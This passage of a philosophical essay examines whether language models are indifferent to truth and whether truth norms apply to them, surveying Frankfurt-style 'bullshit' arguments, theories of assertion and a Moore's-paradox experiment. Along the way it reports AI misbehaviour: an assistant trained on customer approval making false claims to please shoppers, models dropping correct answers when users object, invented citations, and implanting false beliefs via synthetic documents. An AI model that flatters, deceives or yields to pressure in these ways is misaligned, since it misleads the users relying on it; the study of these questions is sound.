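A model could still learn a document's contents after recognising the document as artificial. In *Believe It or Not*, Llama 3.3 70B rated most of the training documents as highly synthetic before it was trained on them. After training, the models rated the documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model had.

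## Whether language models are indifferent to truth

A model that repeats an implanted falsehood is wrong, but its answer may still match its internal estimate of what is true. Some philosophers have a different objection: language models produce statements, even correct ones, without regard for whether they are true, and the right word for such statements is "bullshit".

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

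The technical sense of "bullshit" comes from Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986. It gives as an example an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like.

Pascal wasn't lying, because she did feel bad. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein was disgusted because she described her feeling without considering whether the description was accurate. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

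A liar can't be indifferent to truth in this way. Someone who lies about having twenty dollars in their pocket must have a view about what is in it. A Fourth of July orator who praises the founders of the United States as divinely guided may not care what the audience believes about history, as long as it thinks the speaker is a patriot. The orator's statements could be true. In a passage quoted by Language Log, Frankfurt writes that bullshitters necessarily try to deceive us about what they are up to, which he calls their "enterprise".

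Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Frankfurt's clearest cases include advertising and politics, where specialists use market research and opinion polls to choose every word.

Frankfurt therefore describes two features of bullshit, indifference to truth and deception about what one is doing, and philosophers disagree about whether both are necessary. Many, including Stokke and Fallis, don't require deception, according to *Epistemically exploitative bullshit*. Pascal's remark supports them, since she was hardly trying to mislead Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs.

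### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguish soft from hard bullshit in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and without any intent to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, as when someone talks just for the sake of talking. Hard bullshit adds that intent, as when a student who hasn't done the reading writes an essay to seem knowledgeable.

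Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit has these steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is for convincing, human-like text and not for accuracy. So it still does not intend to convey truths.
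5. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth of its utterances.
6. ChatGPT's output is therefore bullshit.

As stated, step 5 would also count liars as indifferent to truth, since they don't intend to convey truths either. Hicks and colleagues avoid this result by adding that ChatGPT cannot care about hiding the truth.

The case for hard bullshit needs two more premises. One is that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and so to seem like a conversation partner with beliefs and aims. The other is that this function amounts to an intention. Hicks and colleagues offer two reasons to accept the premise about intention. First, training resembles artificial selection, such as animal breeding, and some philosophers use selection processes to explain how mental states can be about something. Second, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends attributing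 beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Hicks and colleagues admit that both ideas are controversial.

They argue that a model can be right more often than chance without any concern for truth, as a human bullshitter can, because true sentences are often likely continuations of a text. In their view, ChatGPT's correct answers are therefore bullshit too.

### Whether something that cannot care can be indifferent

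In 2025, Gunkel and Coghlan replied to the original argument in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that had published it. *Output first* (Wyatt, 2026) reports their objection, among others, that human bullshitters can care whether their statements are true, even when they don't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a language model could care about anything. If indifference is an attitude, something with no attitudes can't be indifferent, and step 5 fails.

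Hicks and colleagues can answer that by indifference they mean only a lack of concern for truth. But that definition also applies to a rock. They reply that ChatGPT differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like speech, and from a pen or a dictionary because its design makes attempts at bullshit effective.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts the negative sense for the sake of argument but objects that models may not be speaking at all. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi" without greeting anyone. Similarly, if speech requires intentions and models have none, their output contains no utterances for them to be indifferent about. This objection depends on whether models can assert anything, which is a separate dispute.

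The reply about rocks also makes the argument depend mostly on the claim in step 4 that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text instead of accurate text. ChatGPT and a rock both lack concern for truth, so only ChatGPT's design can explain why it produces bullshit and a rock doesn't. This is so even if ChatGPT has no intentions.

Gunkel and Coghlan also object that comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person. This is awkward for the three philosophers, who make the same complaint about the word "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that calling ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" reduces the risk of treating it like a person. They also worry that attributing agency to a program shifts blame away from its users and programmers. Their argument for soft bullshit avoids the objection because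 it works even if ChatGPT has no intentions, but the argument that the model itself is a hard bullshitter is still open to it.

### Whether the design leaves out truth

The description of ChatGPT's design in step 4 fits pre-training much better than it fits later stages of training. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

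A defender of the original argument could say that developers want accuracy only because accurate text is more convincing. Hicks and colleagues similarly think that a model uses databases to make its responses more convincing, not to convey information. But an employee who checks facts only to keep a job still makes statements that depend on the facts. To find out whether a system produces what is true or what is convincing, researchers need cases where the two differ, such as the simulated shop where a false claim would please the customer.

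The argument also depends on what a function is. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the critique has implausible implications and uses several philosophical accounts of function to explain why it fails. One is Larry Wright's, in which a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. Suppose developers train two versions of a model and release one because it gives more correct answers. By Wright's account, giving correct answers is part of that model's function. If they chose it because raters liked its replies, pleasing people would be part of its function instead. Whether the comparison with artificial selection supports or undermines the charge therefore depends on the model.

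### Fisher's mindless bullshitting

Fisher also thinks the answer varies from model to model, and proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't mention mental states. The term means answering a request for facts without first assessing whether the answer is true. A request for a short story isn't a request for facts, so an invented plot doesn't count.

Fisher gives an example in which ChatGPT seemed to stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked it to describe the time that John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a summer event in 1992, laughing onlookers and a soaked, smiling Major. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of this. Fisher first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, but acknowledges that other users were still getting false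 accounts. Because ChatGPT's replies are partly random, two of them are very weak evidence of a change.

A program could check a finished answer against online sources before the user sees it, then remove or flag anything doubtful. Or it could recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to other software. For example, ChatGPT could send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, which calculates it from their coordinates. Fisher's definition doesn't require the sources to be good or the answer to be true. It would even clear a model that checked its answers and released only the false ones, although this would resemble lying.

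It is hard to decide what counts as assessing whether a statement is true. Fisher assumes that ordinary next-word generation doesn't include such an assessment. Yet researchers have found information about truth in models' activations, and in some experiments, shifting activations along a direction associated with truth made correct answers more likely. If this information affects an answer, the model may have assessed the statement to some extent without any external check. A model can also retrieve an answer without assessing it, since it may repeat a page's claims whether or not they are true.

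### The mechanism, the training goal and the designers

The claim that language models are indifferent to truth can refer to how they work, what their training rewards, or what their makers want. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others.

Some critics argue that truth plays no part in what a language model does, because the model predicts tokens. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a 2026 paper, replies that a low-level explanation of a complex system does not exclude a higher-level one. For example, an engineer could explain everything a pocket calculator displays in terms of its circuits, without mentioning addition, but the display would still depend on the sum.

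DeVilling argues that a system whose reward function is indifferent to truth "is already bullshitting", even if there is no bullshitter. This description fits the pre-training loss but not a reward for verified answers. But a training goal that is indifferent to truth can still produce a model that is sensitive to it. Small networks trained only to predict text learned to separate true statements from false ones when this improved their predictions. A goal that depends entirely on truth can also produce indifference, because right-or-wrong scoring encourages a model to guess when it has almost no information.

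Other definitions depend on the designers. Liang and colleagues attribute one to Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense and so define its bullshit by what its designers intend. Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, requires that a bullshitter disregard truth, not disclose this, and have an ulterior motive. Gorrieri attributes the motive to the manufacturer, OpenAI, which benefits when users stay in the chat. ChatGPT doesn't disclose the disregard because it presents its answers confidently, without acknowledging that they are based on probabilities.

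This puts the responsibility on people, as Hicks and colleagues also want to do. But it means that whether an answer is bullshit can depend on who released the model. If a university released a copy of the same model with no commercial motive, the copy's output might not be bullshit, even if it was word for word the same. A company could also sincerely want a truthful model and still produce one that makes pleasing claims regardless of the facts, because it relied on raters who couldn't check the answers.

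Liang and colleagues argue that models can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They define a model's "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritises, and its "effective belief" as how it internally represents reality. In the strict sense, a model bullshits if it presents a claim as its belief, without regard for whether it is true, to serve an end it doesn't disclose. These definitions allow experiments to address the dispute, and the answer can differ between models. But they set a low bar for intentions, since even a thermostat prioritises reaching a certain temperature. The Bullshit Index also measures only how far a model's claims are unrelated to its estimates, so evidence of a hidden aim has to come from elsewhere, such as the rewards used in training.

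### Judging the output

Gunkel and Coghlan would rather define bullshit by the flaws in a text, such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness. They argue that a good definition should apply to only some model outputs, because models don't always produce bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this with two requests. ChatGPT, asked for five recent articles on theories of truth, lists five that don't exist. Claude, asked to review a draft paper, finds real flaws the writer had missed. Both replies are bullshit according to Hicks and colleagues' argument, but most people would use the word only for the first.

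In Wyatt's own definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This simplifies an account by Florian Cova, who imagines a waiter in Nice describing sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". Cova points out that the name depends on what is in the dish, so bullshit can be sensitive to truth.

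This definition fits ordinary usage well, but it loses Frankfurt's distinction between bullshit and error. By this definition, a researcher who carefully measures the wrong thing and sincerely reports a useless result would produce bullshit. The definition also can't be used to tell whether a model is indifferent to truth, because it is not based on how the model arrived at its answer.

### Four test cases

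The table applies six definitions to an accurate thermometer, an actor who announces on stage that the king is dead, a student, and a chat model that abstains when its internal estimate is low. The student takes a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers and, when unsure, picks the option that seems most likely.

| Bullshit requires | Thermometer | Actor | Student | Abstaining model |
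|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for truth (Hicks and colleagues, soft) | Yes, unless design matters | Yes, unless only assertions count | No | Yes, unless design matters |
| No concern for truth, and intent to mislead about the activity (Hicks and colleagues, hard) | No | No | No | Only if a function can be an intention |
| A factual answer without an assessment (Fisher) | No, if measuring is assessing | No | No | No, if an internal estimate is an assessment |
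| Undisclosed disregard for truth with an ulterior motive (Gorrieri) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Claims that disregard effective beliefs and serve an undisclosed end (Liang and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| No help to the inquiry (Wyatt) | No | No | Yes, even if correct | Usually not |

The thermometer is a problem for the purely negative definition because it has no concern for truth, yet its reading depends on the temperature more closely than most human statements depend on what they describe. Hicks and colleagues could exclude it on the grounds that its makers designed it to be accurate, but the same reasoning would exclude a chat model whose developers had successfully trained it for accuracy.

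Claims that are unrelated to the speaker's beliefs aren't always bullshit. An actor's lines would probably score high on the Bullshit Index because a script determines them, but the audience knows this and isn't misled. The same applies to a chat model that a user has asked to play a character.

A student who guesses on an exam wants to be right, so the student is not indifferent to truth. But a lucky guess misleads the examiner about what the student knows, so it fails Wyatt's test even when it is correct. A model trained with right-or-wrong scoring is more like this student than like Frankfurt's orator. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for the same person are also weak evidence of indifference, because a model that lacks the fact cannot disregard it.

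The definitions differ most clearly on models trained to abstain, which refused far more often on questions they were likely to get wrong. This is evidence against indifference under Fisher's definition if an internal estimate counts as an assessment, and under Liang and colleagues' definition if the refusals follow the model's estimates. It does not affect the argument from lack of concern, which would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. That argument depends only on whether models have intentions or, if design matters, on how developers train them.

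By contrast, the increase in false claims after approval training in the shop experiment is good evidence of growing, though incomplete, indifference by Liang and colleagues' definition. It also fits Gorrieri's definition, since the reward was a customer's satisfaction. Gemma's false answers on "opposite day", however, are evidence against indifference, because a model has to distinguish true statements from false ones to reverse them reliably.

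Errors alone are weaker evidence of indifference to truth. Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for truth over a consistent error, but nothing in their corpus marked which solutions were true, so this result doesn't establish that they disregarded an internal estimate. Wyatt's account of bullshit, however, concerns false and useless answers, so ordinary accuracy tests are relevant evidence of it, whatever the model's internal estimates were.

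## Whether truth is a standard that models are subject to

Calling a model's answer bullshit, or even a mistake, criticizes the answer, but the model may not be at fault. If a phone book contains a wrong number, its publisher has made a mistake but the book hasn't broken any rule, whereas a person who gives out a wrong number may have. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model is more like the book or the person. Evidence that a model's answers are true, or depend on the facts, doesn't settle this, because something can do what a rule requires without being subject to the rule.

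### Five relations to a norm

A norm is a rule or standard for how something ought to be. The table uses a speed limit of 50 km/h to distinguish five ways something can relate to a norm.

| Relation | Example with the speed limit | Counterpart for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming: doing what the norm requires, for any reason | A tractor that cannot go faster than 40 km/h | A model whose statements are true |
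| Tracking: changing when the requirement changes | A car with a speed limiter that reads road signs | A model that would answer differently if the facts were different |
| Being subject: the norm applies, so a departure is a fault | A driver who has not noticed the sign | A model whose false statements are mistakes on its part |
| Following: doing what the norm requires because the norm requires it | A driver who slows down because of the limit | A model that withholds a claim because one ought not to assert falsehoods |
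| Being answerable: others can hold one responsible for a breach | A driver whom the police can fine | A model that users can rightly blame for a false claim |

One of these relations can hold without another. A driver who misses the sign and does 70 is subject to the limit without conforming to it or following it. A diplomat with immunity is also subject to it, but the police cannot fine the diplomat. The law can also make a car's owner answerable for someone else's speeding.

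Norm-following is especially hard to identify from behaviour. In *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance*, Galoob and Hill (2014) argue that complying with some norms takes more than acting and deliberating as they direct, because the norm itself has to figure in the person's deliberation. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described "pattern-governed" behaviour, which falls short of this. The pattern appears because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it, not because anyone intends it (quoted in Auerbach, *Sellars on Following a Rule*).

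Sellars's description fits reward training closely. A model may say "I don't know" at the right moments because training rewarded abstaining more than guessing. If it first writes "I should be accurate here," that is weak evidence that it is following a norm, since training may have reinforced that sentence too.

### What a model's internal states are for

A model could be subject to a truth norm without following it, just as a driver can be subject to a speed limit without knowing about it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models are. They assume that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their argument has these steps:

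1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, so a state can be a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard for a model's internal states depends on what those states are supposed to do.
3. In a base model, they are supposed only to help match the probabilities of the training text.
4. A false state can do this well, so truth is not its standard, and a base model has no beliefs.
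5. Other kinds of training or design can give a model's states the further function of being true.
6. States with that function can be beliefs, and they are defective if they are false.

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways to bring about the change in step 5. Raters can reward truthful answers during fine-tuning. Developers can also connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it from the start on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because the change depends on the purpose of the states, not on how accurate they turn out to be.

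If Sinhababu is right that the way a state functions is enough to make it a belief, step 1 fails. A base model might then have beliefs, but even if it does, that would not show that truth is a standard for the model.

### Two models with identical weights

Hofweber and colleagues' account distinguishes text chosen for its truth from text that happens to be true, with the odd consequence that two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs. Suppose two laboratories train the same network on the same million articles, in the same order and with the same random settings, so that the final weights are identical. One laboratory had fact-checkers reject any article that contained an error. The other selected the articles for good grammar, and by luck they were all true. Asked for an obscure person's birthday, both models give the same wrong date. On this account, the first model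 may have a false belief, while the second has no belief.

No test of the two models' outputs or activations could reveal this difference. That alone doesn't refute the account, because ordinary objects can also differ in ways that no test of the objects themselves could reveal. Suppose a locksmith cuts a piece of metal to fit a certain lock, and an identical piece turns up in a scrap heap. If neither opens the lock, only the locksmith's piece is a defective key.

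The two models also differ in how their training articles were selected. If one of the articles had contained an error, the fact-checkers would have rejected it, while the other laboratory would have kept it. The finished weights are identical, so they are equally sensitive to the facts. But if the method of producing answers includes choosing the articles, the model trained on fact-checked articles gives more truth-sensitive answers.

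The harder problem is that both laboratories ran the same training, in which the immediate effect of every weight adjustment was to make the next token of an article more probable. When raters reward truthfulness, the reward can favour a state because it leads to true answers. The fact-checkers favoured certain articles, but nothing in the training favoured a state for being true rather than for predicting those articles. For truth to be the standard for these states, the purpose of the selection would have to carry over to them. Hofweber and colleagues say only that it is "arguable" that it does, and acknowledge that the exact requirements for a standard of truth are unclear. If a purpose were enough, a laboratory that intended to select true articles but checked them carelessly could still produce a model with truth as its standard.

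One response is to stop deriving a model's function from its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) opposes an influential approach that explains what AI models represent by appeal to "etiological" functions, which come from a system's causal history. The paper is about representation, but the same choice arises for standards of correctness. If a model's function depended on its present use, the two identical models would have the same standard whenever people used them in the same way. But a base model would then be subject to a standard of truth when someone used it as an encyclopedia and not when someone else used it to write a novel.

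### Raters who reward what they believe

Hofweber and colleagues also raise an objection to the claim about fine-tuning. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so perhaps the model's states acquire only the function of matching the raters' beliefs. If every rater thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that answered "Sydney" would be doing what the training selected it to do.

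They respond that similar doubts arise elsewhere. A camera might connect a model only to how things look, and philosophers have long asked whether human perception connects people to the world or only to appearances. They leave these problems open and conclude that fine-tuned models "might well" have beliefs.

People's beliefs are connected to truth indirectly, through perception, so an indirect connection can't by itself rule out that a model has beliefs. But this comparison doesn't show that a particular course of training gave a model the function of being truthful. As Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer illustrates, it may not be possible to tell from the rewards whether a model's states have that function or the function of predicting the rater's verdict.

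Perception has an advantage here because physical consequences can reveal its errors. Someone who misjudges the height of a step will stumble, whatever anyone believes about it. A program that runs a model's code or checks its proof gives similar feedback, so the argument is stronger for models trained on such checks than for models trained on opinions. In the shop experiment, the reward was a customer's satisfaction, so the argument does not support a standard of truth there. It implies that the additional training gave the assistant's states the function of pleasing customers.

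### Whether models ought to be consistent

If truth is a standard for a model's states, other standards may follow from it, such as coherence norms, which concern how beliefs fit together. One such norm is that nobody ought to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this norm does not apply to a base model because its training text is full of contradictions. A model that learned the text well would reflect them, so requiring consistency would work against what the model is supposed to do. People, by contrast, learn from a world without contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

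The norm against contradictory beliefs applies to a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, which is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because they fail to meet norms that do apply. A base model that assents to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is like the toaster, while a properly fine-tuned model that does so is like the person.

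This reasoning doesn't extend directly to degrees of belief, or credences, because a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, though it can be closer to the truth or further from it. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation, although the two should add up to 1. We can measure these credences' total inaccuracy by squaring each one's distance from the truth value of its statement (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the results.

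| Credences in p and not-p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whether or not p is true. If a model's states ought to be as accurate as possible, the model therefore has a reason to avoid the incoherent pair, even without information about whether p is true.

A model can also be coherent without being subject to a norm of coherence. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small language models on artificial texts. They argue that these models have consistent and probabilistically coherent degrees of belief and can revise them given new evidence. If so, the models conform to coherence norms, but this does not settle whether incoherence would be a fault in them. On Hofweber and colleagues' account,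 that depends on the purpose of the training.

### Whether the output means anything

A speaker can break the truth norm for assertion only by saying something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models say nothing. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

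In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helped determine what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to understand something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also extend the point beyond ambiguous words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

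Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, replies that maps, diagrams and written inscriptions have no intentions either, yet people draw inferences from them, correct them and act on them. On this view, a language model's output can have content because of its place in such practices. A defender of Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a mapmaker had intentions, whereas nobody intended the particular sentence a model produces. But Leighton also describes a note reading "It's raining" that someone scribbled absent-mindedly, without meaning to communicate. A passer-by can still take it as information about the weather.

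Even if a model's outputs are literally meaningless, researchers can still measure their accuracy. They can score "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as true by reading it as ordinary English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from such text. But a model whose sentences had no meaning could not assert anything false, so it could not break a norm of assertion.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversations with chatbots as make-believe. The user pretends that the chatbot is a character who can assert things, much as a child pretends that a cardboard box is a fire engine. A false answer would then break the truth norm only within the pretence. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that this leaves no substantial difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop.

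### Function and sanctions

Even if a model's sentences have meaning, the model may not be asserting them. A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone produces a meaningful sentence without making a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of assertion into descriptive theories and normative theories, which hold that norms are essential to the practice. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, one influential view is that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. If such theories are right, anything that asserts is bound by the relevant norm, so deciding whether models assert also decides whether that norm applies to what they say.

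DeVilling assumes that language models make assertions. In DeVilling's view, a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar presents itself as being in a position to know, and so violates a norm that applies to anyone who makes such a claim.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, disagree. They hold that a speaker can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly that of being true or informative, and the people it interacts with can sanction it. The outputs of base models lack a descriptive function. The outputs of models fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying faithful to a source, may have one, but these models cannot be sanctioned.

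As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think sanctions are possible only under three conditions:

- Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and fine-tuning on human ratings may make a model sensitive to users' assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a current chatbot. For the loss to be bad for it, the chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

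They defend the last condition with an imaginary thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to what people think of its readings, but it doesn't seem to make assertions, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it. The example suggests that low rewards in training are not sanctions either. They change what a model does, as recalibration changes the thermometer, but this doesn't show that the model is worse off in the way a company is when users lose trust in its chatbot.

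### Whether someone else makes the assertion

Since companies have something to lose, some philosophers treat chatbots as proxies for people or organisations. Williams and Bayne recount Philip Nickel's original example, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but Nickel holds that her father is the one responsible for what she says.

The proxy account works best when someone has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne point out that usually nobody has endorsed an ordinary chatbot's answer in this way. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy reads out a script, someone else is making the assertion, but a proxy who is free to choose the words is asserting something about what the other person thinks. That requires the very abilities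 that are in dispute.

Being liable for the harm a claim causes is different from having made the claim. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make in speech are tied to the particular speaker. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, a court might make the company refund the money, just as the law might make a car's owner pay a fine. That would not mean the company had asserted anything about the television.

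Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes that norms apply only to the human side of an exchange with a language model. People decide whether an output is correct, take responsibility for it and determine whether it counts as a reason for anything. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge and sanction the speaker, and that no behaviour can prove that a system occupies such a position. Even perfect accuracy or reliable reports on its own internal states would not change a model's position.

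Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position. Suppose a chatbot had its own bank account, and the law let customers challenge its claims by suing it for money. Under Butlin and Viebahn's conditions, losing the money would be a sanction only if it was bad for the chatbot.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think people in this dispute are wrong to treat assertion as all or nothing. A toddler who is asked what they did today may say "zoo!". This resembles an assertion, but the toddler may only partly understand the word, knows little about other people's minds and has no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne call such speech proto-assertion and compare it with a child's first few steps, which are not quite walking.

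Williams and Bayne place chatbots in the same broad category, though with a different mix of abilities. Chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw their statements, and can switch between answering a question and telling a story. They may also have states somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction made it treat false statements as true. The self-cleaning thermometer has none of these abilities, so the category doesn't include every device that responds to feedback.

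Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anyone can partly assert something, any more than one can partly place a bet. But even if assertion is all or nothing, a standard of truth can apply to speakers who are not yet fully responsible for what they say. An adult who hears a toddler call a rhinoceros a dinosaur will correct the word without blaming the child. A chatbot might similarly be subject to correction for falsehoods without being answerable for them.

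### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses "assertion" more narrowly, for the kind of speech that ideally passes on knowledge through cooperation. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for each other, which means they are disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Almotahari argues that present-day models cannot assert, because asserting requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker and these models cannot have discursive respect.

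The argument that models lack respect is based on what users owe them. In a cooperative activity, someone who receives respect ought to return it, because otherwise they benefit without contributing their share. Walking away while someone is mid-sentence therefore calls for an explanation or an apology, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering does not. If the chatbot respected the user, the user would owe it respect in return. Since the user owes it none, the chatbot does not respect the user, on this argument.

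The argument is weakest where it moves from what users owe a chatbot to what the chatbot is disposed to do. A model could reliably give users what they need and still have no interests that a user could harm by closing the tab. Almotahari allows for unreturned respect towards young children and pets, but says that adults who talk to them are acting as caretakers, not as equal partners. Chatbots might be another exception, for a different reason. Almotahari would reply that a disposition that creates no obligations cannot be respect. That reply protects the conclusion, but it makes assertion depend on a speaker's moral standing, so a model could track the facts as closely as any expert and still not be asserting anything.

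### Responding to a norm and owning it

Leighton accepts that models take part in language but distinguishes two things that people usually do together. A system is norm-sensitive if it detects departures from a norm and adjusts its output. It is norm-responsible only if it recognises its statements as its own commitments, for which others can hold it to account. Leighton thinks current models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible, and regards this as a difference in kind, whereas Williams and Bayne describe a scale of partial abilities.

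In Leighton's example, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model agrees, apologises and repeats the correct answer. In a new conversation, it might answer "Sydney" again. Leighton takes this to show that the model adjusted its output without committing itself to anything.

But forgetting a correction doesn't show that the original claim carried no commitment. A person with severe memory loss might repeat a mistake a minute after admitting it and still have meant each admission. Leighton's more general reason to doubt that the model owns its claims is that retrieving an earlier statement is different from treating it as binding. A model with a stored memory could avoid repeating "Sydney" without treating its earlier correction as binding.

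The example also leaves open which norm the model is sensitive to, because truth and politeness would both require "You're right, I apologise" here. If the user wrongly insisted that the capital is Sydney, the same reply would be polite but false. When chat models in Yao and colleagues' tests abandoned correct answers after the user objected without giving a reason, they were adjusting to the user's disapproval and not to the facts.

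### An experiment on Moore's paradox

A model might also have learned what a norm of assertion requires of other speakers. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it often rains without one's knowledge, yet it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and here the speaker also denies believing it.

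The researchers tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 200 statements. Each statement had three versions, such as an ordinary sentence ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a Moore's sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). The models had to say whether the speaker made sense. Overall, they accepted ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and contradictions least often. People rank the three types in the same order.

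Two further tests suggest that the models were not just recognising a familiar string of words. In the first, rewording Moore's sentences generally made them no more acceptable. In the second, a teacher had asked Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. This setting removes the absurdity, because people can read out a sentence without vouching for it. For models that reasoned before answering, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first part wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points.

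Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to rate how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, and it is safe, but Robin believes that it isn't. Nearly all the models rated it possible that Robin would say the walkway was not safe. Most models' ratings fitted a rule of asserting only what one believes better than a rule of asserting what one's evidence supports. For all but one model, some other rule fitted the ratings better than a rule of saying whatever is true.

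This is weaker evidence against a truth norm than it may seem, because the models were rating what Robin was likely to say, not what Robin ought to say. Someone who sincerely tries to assert only truths will assert what they believe, even when the belief is false.

Finally, the researchers reversed the task by giving the models one of Moore's sentences and asking which situations Robin might be in. A model that reasoned about Robin as a speaker would choose the situations in which it had said Robin might use that sentence. Many models also chose situations in which they had ruled it out, such as the one with the walkway. On average, each family of models chose between 2% and 34% of the ruled-out situations without written reasoning, and between 27% and 58% with it. The Qwen models and Haiku often named Moore in their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the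 paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They treat the written reasoning only as supporting evidence, because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Consistent answers would have shown that the models represented the norm well, but not that they were bound by it. A chess commentator can spot an illegal move without being in the game. Inconsistent answers don't show that the models are exempt either, since people are bound by many rules of their language that they cannot state or apply consistently to others.

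All of the questions concerned Robin's speech, not the models' own. The shop experiment came closer to testing the models' own speech, because it compared a model's claims with its internal estimates. An assistant that tells a customer a television has 8K resolution, while its internal estimate that this is true is low, resembles the speaker in Moore's paradox, who would say "This television has 8K resolution, but I don't believe that it does". The assistant says only the first half, though the same model might judge the full sentence absurd if Robin said it.
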